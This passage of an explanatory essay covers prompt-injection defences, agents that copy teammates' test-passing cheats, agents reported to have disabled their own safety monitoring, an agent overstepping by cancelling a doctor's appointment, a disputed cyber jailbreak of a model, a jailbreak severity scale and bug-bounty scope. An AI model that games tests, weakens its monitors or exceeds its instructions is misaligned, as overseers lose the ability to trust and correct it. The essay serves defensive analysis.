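| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

With the old reference, training eases off once the model does much better than a model that was easy to fool. The new reference sets the standard at a model that nobody has attacked, so training keeps pushing harder towards it.

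Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as banking.

| Training | Fixed attacks that succeed | Cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 26.9% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
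| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 90.7% |

A company that tested Meta-SecAlign with a fixed list of attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but an attacker who kept revising the message would have succeeded almost as often as against an undefended model. SecPO's 8.8% is a large improvement with no visible loss of usefulness, but the adaptive test covered only 80 cases. Chen and colleagues also assume that someone has already told the model which text is untrusted. This is easy to do for a web page but harder for a paragraph the user copied from somewhere else.

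An agent that resists an injection may still fail to do its work. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs, compared with 41.9% for a small Gemini model. But Haiku completed 52.6% of its tasks when injected text was present, down from 75.0%. A stranger who could not obtain the invoices might still stop the company's assistant from working properly, and loss of availability is one of the harms in the CVE definition.

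### Limiting what the agent can do

Suppose training cuts the stranger's chance of success to 1% per email. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing, and the stranger can send one each to 100 companies if 100 to the same one would look suspicious. (A developer that accepted reports only of injections that work at least half the time would turn this one away.)

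Real attempts are seldom independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters followed injected commands. At least one of ten different attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the estimated chance fell to 93.6% for the same prompt sent ten times, because a model that ignores a message once is more likely to ignore it again.

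The other family of mitigations limits what the agent can do with untrusted text, whatever the agent's disposition, so the number of attempts matters much less. David C recommends a simple version, which he takes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The stranger has no right to send the company's invoices anywhere, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. A conventional program enforces the limit, so the wording of the email can't change it.

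*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates how much such limits could help. Over ten attempts, an instruction telling the small Qwen model to ignore injected commands reduced the attacker's success rate only from 99.8% to 99.5%. One design for a policy monitor, which checks the agent's proposed actions against rules, reduced it to 7.7%, or to 23.1% with a compromised model. However, the researchers calculated the monitor's results without testing it on a real model. The comparison also favors the monitor because a written instruction is a much weaker defense than training.

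A strict defence can make an agent much less useful. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before any model reads untrusted text. In one test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, while a model with SecAlign training did no better than one without a defence. But the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks under CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which filters suspicious text, attackers succeeded 7.5% of the time and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These percentages would all fit a test of 40 cases, where 2.5% would be one successful attack, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

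Filters share a weakness with training, even though they look like a good compromise on those numbers. An attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but an adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Filters can also make an agent much less useful. PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

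Strict limits make an agent less useful because people use agents to avoid spelling everything out. If a user writes "pay the bill Anna sent me", a program can block any other action. But a user who writes "deal with my inbox" wants the assistant to act on the emails' contents, so a rule that ignores those contents defeats the purpose. Vague requests also help attackers. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open and 13.9% when the user had specified the task fully.

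Limits also can't help when the attacker wants the agent to misuse a power it needs. David C mentions a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs and reads a hidden instruction to approve one. Scoring CVs is its job, so a permission check wouldn't stop it. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case in which an agent had to diagnose a patient despite an injected instruction to give a plausible wrong diagnosis. Their trained model gave the correct diagnosis. Across 481 cases in which the injected request resembled the real task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against their model and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

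The email assistant rarely needs to send company documents to unknown addresses, so it makes sense to start by limiting that ability. A human can approve the exceptions. The assistant must be free to write summaries and replies, so training is the main protection against bad summaries and misleading replies.

### Overcompliance without an attacker

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) treat prompt injection as a security failure that causes a safety harm. They point out that an agent can do similar harm without being attacked. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

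In a similar case, which OpenAI described in October 2026, two agents inside the company read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

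An agent may also take another agent's behaviour as permission. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test. In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each program accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

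| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents' own instructions prohibited cheating, and the record was only a file they opened with a tool. The record did not tell anyone to cheat, and no outsider had planted an instruction. An agent that ranked its sources properly would have followed the rule against cheating.

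Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent a method that works. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat 96% of the time when the record showed it as accepted, and 68% of the time when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label therefore mattered, but most agents copied the method even without the permission. A single sentence explaining that programs that pass the visible tests are accepted led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

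This looks more like deference to whatever the system seems to accept than a general tendency to cheat. The behavior also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment can't establish which company's models are more honest.

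The cheating also spread between agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no label marked anything as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the cheating did not last, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

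Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating starts on its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where it did. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the automatic checker, and fraudulent proofs then spread through a shared library of accepted work, where other agents looked for good techniques.

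### What a security team would notice

A security team that measured only attack success would miss both the weakened monitoring and the copied cheats, because nobody was attacking. A log of denied permissions would also show nothing, because the agents in Vaid's experiments used tools they were allowed to use. Cheating also raised the share of programs that passed the visible tests, which a manager could mistake for progress. David C advises teams to watch for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack, but an agent that copies a working method from another agent may succeed on its first try.

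Weakened monitoring is even harder to notice, because it can reduce the number of alerts, and a week with few alerts looks safe. A team could compare the number of agents running with the number reporting to the monitor and investigate any difference. It could also put the monitor where agents have no permission to change it, which would work whether the agents were overzealous or evasive. To find out which they are, a developer has to study their disposition. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, according to ABC News.

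A high detection rate can also be misleading. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A security team would normally count a rejected submission as a success, but here it could still lead other agents to cheat as long as they could read it.

Measuring the base rate would help only if the test resembled the way the agents work. GPT-5.6 Luna has a cheating rate of 7% when tested alone, but in a team the rate depends on how many agents have seen an accepted cheat. If the rates of 94% for agents that have seen one and 4% for those that haven't held regardless of team size, about 13% of all agents would cheat when one in ten had seen one, and 49% when half had. Vaid therefore recommends testing agents with access to one another's graded work.

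An attacker who could add to the shared record could also exploit this disposition by planting an accepted cheat, much as Vaid did, without writing any instructions for a filter to find. This might be harder than the headline figure suggests, since in one experiment agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

Warnings also worked better when they came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of the agents cheated, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the system had already accepted it. A team that wants to contain such behaviour should therefore record whether its warnings arrive before acceptance, as well as how many bad submissions it catches.

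## The disputed Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government restricted Anthropic's two newest models because researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them. The people who read the report disagreed about whether the model had done anything it should have refused to do, whereas an agent that forwards invoices to a stranger has clearly done something wrong.

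### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and both use the same underlying model. Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

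The times for 11 and 12 June below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the other dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells administration officials about its researchers' findings |
| 12 June, 1 pm Eastern time | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
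| 12 June, about 5:30 pm | The White House informs Anthropic by letter that export controls apply to both models |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

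The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, and that President Trump then approved the restriction. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its role is hard to explain as simple rivalry. At least five other companies also called officials before the shutdown.

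### What the researchers had found

CyberScoop reported that the administration reasoned that if U.S. researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The case for the controls therefore depended on the technique giving people access to capabilities that only Mythos had.

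Anthropic tested that assumption by giving the same tasks to weaker models. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. While the controls were in force, Anthropic had described the reported finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

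This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers worked with code whose flaws were either already public or planted on purpose. It is not surprising that weaker models can find such flaws. To learn whether the technique also unlocked Fable 5's rarer abilities, someone would have had to try it on flaws that only a model like Mythos can find.

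Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and the government has not published evidence that it did. According to the source at Anthropic, officials did not give the company details of the threat when they told it to take the models down. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

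The government's second complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have moved to fix the problem or pause access. That complaint could be fair even if the finding was minor, because nobody could be sure on 12 June how far the technique went. But Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance, the government had not objected, and 90 minutes is very little time to investigate.

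### Whether the model should have refused

Moussouris wrote that the reported jailbreak was "not a guardrail bypass." In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people who defend software need every day, and the model had given it. She added that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

In Fortune, Kahn (2026) attributes a more cautious argument to her, that the jailbreak was easy but Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk from attackers who use it. Whether there was a bypass depends on what the safeguards were for. The more cautious argument could be right even if there was one, but it requires estimating how much attackers and defenders each gain.

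More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls, according to Techzine. Their call shows how widely the profession disliked the controls, but it adds little evidence about the finding, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. She acknowledges that her colleagues had not.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because the skills involved are useful for both attack and defense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps an attacker exploit it and a defender patch it first. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a four-category list of what Fable 5's safeguards should and should not block.

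| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
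| Benign | Debugging, fixing flaws someone has already identified | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin". It deliberately made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got past the safeguards only for requests within this margin, which Anthropic wanted to block just as a precaution.

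Most of the Amazon findings fit that description, but the exploit demonstration fits less well. Developing exploits is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Moussouris describes the code in the report as scripts for testing patches. The code may be both an exploit and a patch test, because trying an attack is a good way to find out whether a patch stops it. Whether running such a script is a test or an attack depends on whose software it is run against, and a model usually lacks that information.

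*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent. That would not help here, because the Amazon researchers meant no harm and an attacker might send the same request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by their content and letting each organisation adjust refusals to the risk it accepts. That would make a model more consistent, but two organisations with different risk tolerances could still disagree about the same reply.

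Anthropic's account is the most convincing of the three, because a jailbreak need not produce anything harmful to count as one. The researchers found a real gap in the safeguards, and nothing published suggests that much harm could come through it. The gap undercuts the claim Anthropic officials reportedly made to the administration on 12 June that the report showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Moussouris's objection is to the safety margin. If she is right that a model should always give this kind of help, the mistake was trying to block it.

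### The added classifier

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from replying when they detect a dangerous request or output. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour it described. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

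Anthropic responded as one would to a vulnerability, by identifying a particular technique, changing a component around the model, and measuring how often the technique still worked. It did not report retraining Fable 5. Anyone who thought the model was too willing to help with attacks would have wanted to change its judgement instead, and Moussouris's view implied that nothing needed to change.

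Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a small increase could interrupt many more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier sees a million routine coding requests and 100 attempts to use the technique. If it blocks 99% of the attempts and wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the routine requests, it stops 99 attempts and interrupts 5,000 legitimate requests. The true ratio could be better or worse, and the block rate alone doesn't show it because it leaves out false alarms.

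In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this. Defenders whose requests trip the classifier get a weaker model, and most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that American export controls don't cover. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter for security professionals, describes an example of the problem defenders face. Fable 5's safeguards stopped the writer's search for recent research on jailbreaks and passed it to Opus 4.8.

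Moussouris was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, if a fix means that the technique stops working, but the fix did make the model less useful for defence, as she said it would. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, so the model may regain some of that usefulness.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Outside testers had a similar problem with developers. Adam Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

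Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
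- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

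Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They may then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick remedy or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is 0, however, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Suppose a consultant finds a way to make a model plan how an intruder could spread through a hospital's network after breaking in.

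| Axis | What the consultant found | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The plans save a skilled intruder several days, but about a third of them don't work | Fairly high |
| Breadth | The technique works on several kinds of network but does not produce malware | Middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first try | High |
| Discoverability | It took the consultant three months to find, and only the developer knows about it | 0 |

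Some of the plans fail, and the intruder needs expertise to recognise which ones, so the capability gain is lower. Suppose the total puts the jailbreak at CJS-2. If someone then posts the technique on a public forum, discoverability rises from 0 to the full score, and the jailbreak might become CJS-3 although the model has not changed. If the developer also expects a remedy to take months, the assessors could raise the rating again. If free models can produce equally good plans two years later, a new assessment would give a capability gain of 0, and the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

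Anthropic illustrates the last point with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but one that did so today would add no capability because every scanner already detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's other examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

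In June, Anthropic officials told the administration that the Amazon technique was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same thing. In a CJS rating, the technique's simplicity would raise the scores for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, but the comparison with other models would lower the score for capability gain. If that score fell to 0, the other scores would not count. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to the suspension would probably be rated CJS-0 or not much higher.

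That result is reasonable if the evidence is right, but it also suits the company that drafted the scale. An official who suspected that the technique could release more of Mythos's abilities would have given a higher score for capability gain. The two sides would have seen from the scale where they disagreed, but they would still have needed to test the technique on harder targets to settle the disagreement.

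Adding the scores also has a drawback. A technique that is broad, easy and well known but gives attackers only a small advantage can get a higher total than one that gives a few experts a very large advantage. Assessors can correct this by raising the second technique's rating, but the rules don't let them lower the rating of the first.

### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws, as a precedent. A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with how much this would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system.

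A CJS rating has no direct equivalent of that damage, because the system that runs a jailbroken model can keep working normally while the model helps someone attack a different system. The CJS scale instead measures how much the model helps, so a rating depends on what other tools exist, unlike a CVSS base score. Log4Shell still has the base score of 10 that it had in 2021, while the rating of a jailbreak that gets a model to find it has fallen to nothing. Accounting for other tools is an improvement when deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can use another one. It also means that a rating can go out of date within months, and that assessors need to know what every widely available model can do.

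Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score alone does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system, or how much its owner depends on it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS with a different method for setting federal repair priorities. Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CJS ratings also lack context, because none of the four axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers.

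Resilient Cyber also objects to companies owning the scale by which others judge their models. It would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. OWASP's system covers agent misalignment as well as jailbreaks, so it could in principle score a bad disposition.

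So far this work has remained within the industry. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware, 10 November) that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble Anthropic's closely enough that the proposal may well have grown out of the June draft.

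### Failures that get no score

Anthropic designed the CJS scale only to compare techniques that help people attack computer systems, and it is useful for that. A government or company that used it as a general measure of how dangerous a model is would overlook some serious failures.

When GPT-4o congratulated a user for stopping their medication, no attacker gained anything from the reply, so the capability gain is 0 and scoring stops at CJS-0. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring would also score CJS-0, unless someone found a way to trigger that behavior deliberately.

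Replacing capability gain with harm to the user would not be enough to fix this. Breadth would still be informative, since some models flatter people on many subjects and others on few. But sycophantic replies take no skill to obtain and users come across them without looking, so nearly every case would get the top score for ease and discoverability, and those two axes could no longer separate mild problems from severe ones. An assessor would need to know how often the failure happens in ordinary conversations and how badly it affects users, and a report of a single successful technique includes neither.

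## Who receives the report and who fixes the model

People outside a company find many of its models' failures, and the company's written rules largely determine which team receives their reports. Most of these rules belong to bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security problems. A bounty lists the problems it covers. A report about anything else usually earns nothing, and the company asks the finder to send it elsewhere.

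Suppose a pharmacist tests a chatbot by posing as 40 patients who feel well and have stopped taking their blood thinners. In 14 of the conversations (35%), the chatbot congratulates the patient on listening to their body and never suggests calling a doctor, even though stopping blood thinners can lead to a stroke. The pharmacist used no tricks or hidden text. She has the transcripts and wants someone to fix the model.

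### Where the pharmacist's report would go

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks such as those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. The largest basic reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. The pharmacist has not found an attack of this kind. Google would class her finding as a content issue, a category that includes jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google asks people to report these issues "via in-product feedback", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

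Google has given two reasons for keeping content problems out of its reward programme. The first is that a reward programme is meant to bring in security and abuse reports quickly and is the wrong format for content. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds that in-product feedback records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google therefore expects to fix content problems as one would fix a disposition.

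The second reason is convincing for a single bad reply, since a screenshot sent by email may not show which version wrote it. It is less convincing for the pharmacist, whose evidence is the rate of bad replies, 14 in 40 conversations. If she flagged the 14 one by one, whoever read them might never learn about the other 26 conversations. Product feedback also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and real patients who enjoyed the congratulations would probably not report them.

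OpenAI's rules have changed more. When OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty that April, it excluded the content of model replies unless it had an additional security impact. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reproduces the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report these issues on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

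On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. General jailbreaks are out of scope. The pharmacist's report fits none of the listed categories, but OpenAI may also reward, case by case, flaws that open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

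In 2023 OpenAI assumed that model safety issues had no discrete fix. Under the new clause, the pharmacist can try to show that the issue she reports has one. She might propose a line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to send anyone who has stopped a prescribed drug back to their doctor. This is plausible because a change to the system prompt eased GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. But her line wouldn't help a user whom the chatbot congratulates on ignoring chest pain. The clause gives reporters a reason to propose a narrow fix even when they suspect a broad fault.

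The staff of OpenAI's safety and security bounty programmes sort the submissions and may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and who owns the problem. If the pharmacist picked the wrong programme, her report could still be considered. She could not get a CVE number from OpenAI, however, because its CVE policy excludes model behaviour. OpenAI also generally reserves these numbers for flaws in software it distributes, and a chatbot runs on OpenAI's servers.

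Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope under the May 2026 policy, and Anthropic asks people to email them to a separate address with enough detail for it to replicate the problem. The policy does not mention a reward for these reports. An email would suit the pharmacist better than a feedback button, because she could attach all 40 transcripts and explain how she ran the test. Anthropic (2026) also closed an older disclosure programme that month and directed its security reports to the public bounty.

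The table compares the pharmacist's report with two others that could involve equally dangerous medical consequences.

| What the report describes | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot congratulates patients who have stopped their medication | Product feedback | Safety Bug Bounty at OpenAI's discretion | Separate email address |
| A user obtains the same reply with a jailbreak | Product feedback | Out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns | Separate email address |
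| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent cancel a patient's repeat prescription | Reward programme | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Public bounty if the attack exploits a flaw in Anthropic's code, otherwise probably the email address |

SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope, which seems to conflict with Google's treatment of the hidden text. Google probably pays for an attack's effect rather than its technique. In its 2023 criteria, Google accepted injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. Attacks with that effect are at the top of the 2025 reward table. An injection that only made Gemini say something odd in the reporter's own session would count as content.

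Anthropic's rules can also make the user responsible. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can let the agent edit files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the setting on responsible for this and does not treat it as a vulnerability. It does welcome reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, but expects to close many as duplicates while it works on a general fix.

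### The 50% requirement

OpenAI's condition that a hijacking must reproduce at least half the time applies only to prompt injections from third parties. It makes reports quicker to check. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a tester needs five tries if it works half the time and about 150 if it works one time in fifty.

Checking reports has become a serious problem for security teams. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on how AI is changing the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and more than 700 people registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and many complained of duplicates and of well-written reports that turned out to be wrong. They were discussing conventional software, but a programme for model behaviour would have the same problems, and checking would be harder because a model can give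 a different answer each time.

The 50% rule excludes attacks that would work well in practice, because attackers can try more than once. The cut-off is also imprecise. In ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times about 17% of the time. OpenAI did not specify a number of tries when it announced the programme.

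A threshold like this would be wrong for a disposition, because even a 1% rate would matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A sensible rule would require such reports to state the number of conversations tested, how the tester chose them, and how severe the failures were.

### Jailbreaks that companies pay for

Bounties can handle some model behaviour, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have run them for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts for all ten questions could receive $10,000.

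Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar offer of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, techniques that consistently get past Claude's safeguards on many topics. Anthropic was interested in those that could help someone misuse the model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects. It had earlier run an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, which Anthropic announced together with the draft severity scale.

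These jailbreaks resemble an ordinary bug in that the company can specify in advance what counts as success, here a prompt that gets ten answers, and check for it. Like flattery, though, they are not a flaw in a particular line of code.

A company could try something similar for harmful medical flattery. It might write 50 patient scenarios, have doctors agree on the warning each reply must contain, and pay people who find harmless-looking messages that make the model omit the warning. This would work quite well for the pharmacist's case, because a missing warning is easy to recognise, but badly for milder flattery, since even experts disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. The bounty would also reward people for finding the worst messages, so the company would have to measure separately how often ordinary patients encounter the fault.

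### Whether a model should have a CVE number

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the strongest argument for keeping model behaviour out of vulnerability catalogues. NVIDIA says a CVE number is meant to let developers and security teams identify a particular fixable weakness and act on it, and it thinks most CVE numbers proposed for models would describe something else. Some describe flaws in the software that loads or serves the model. Others concern supply-chain tampering, which has separate safeguards. The rest describe statistical properties, such as bias or a tendency to memorise training data, which NVIDIA says developers must handle when they design the application.

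NVIDIA compares this with an attack that extracts data from a database one bit at a time through chosen queries. The database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the queries on. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds to a jailbreak is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit hostile input.

The comparison works well for agents with dangerous permissions but less well for a model's replies. As David C explains in an article on SQL injection, developers can reliably keep hostile commands out of a database but not out of a model. In the pharmacist's case, there is no hostile input to detect. A developer could add a second model to check medical replies, but it would be compensating for a fault in the first model.

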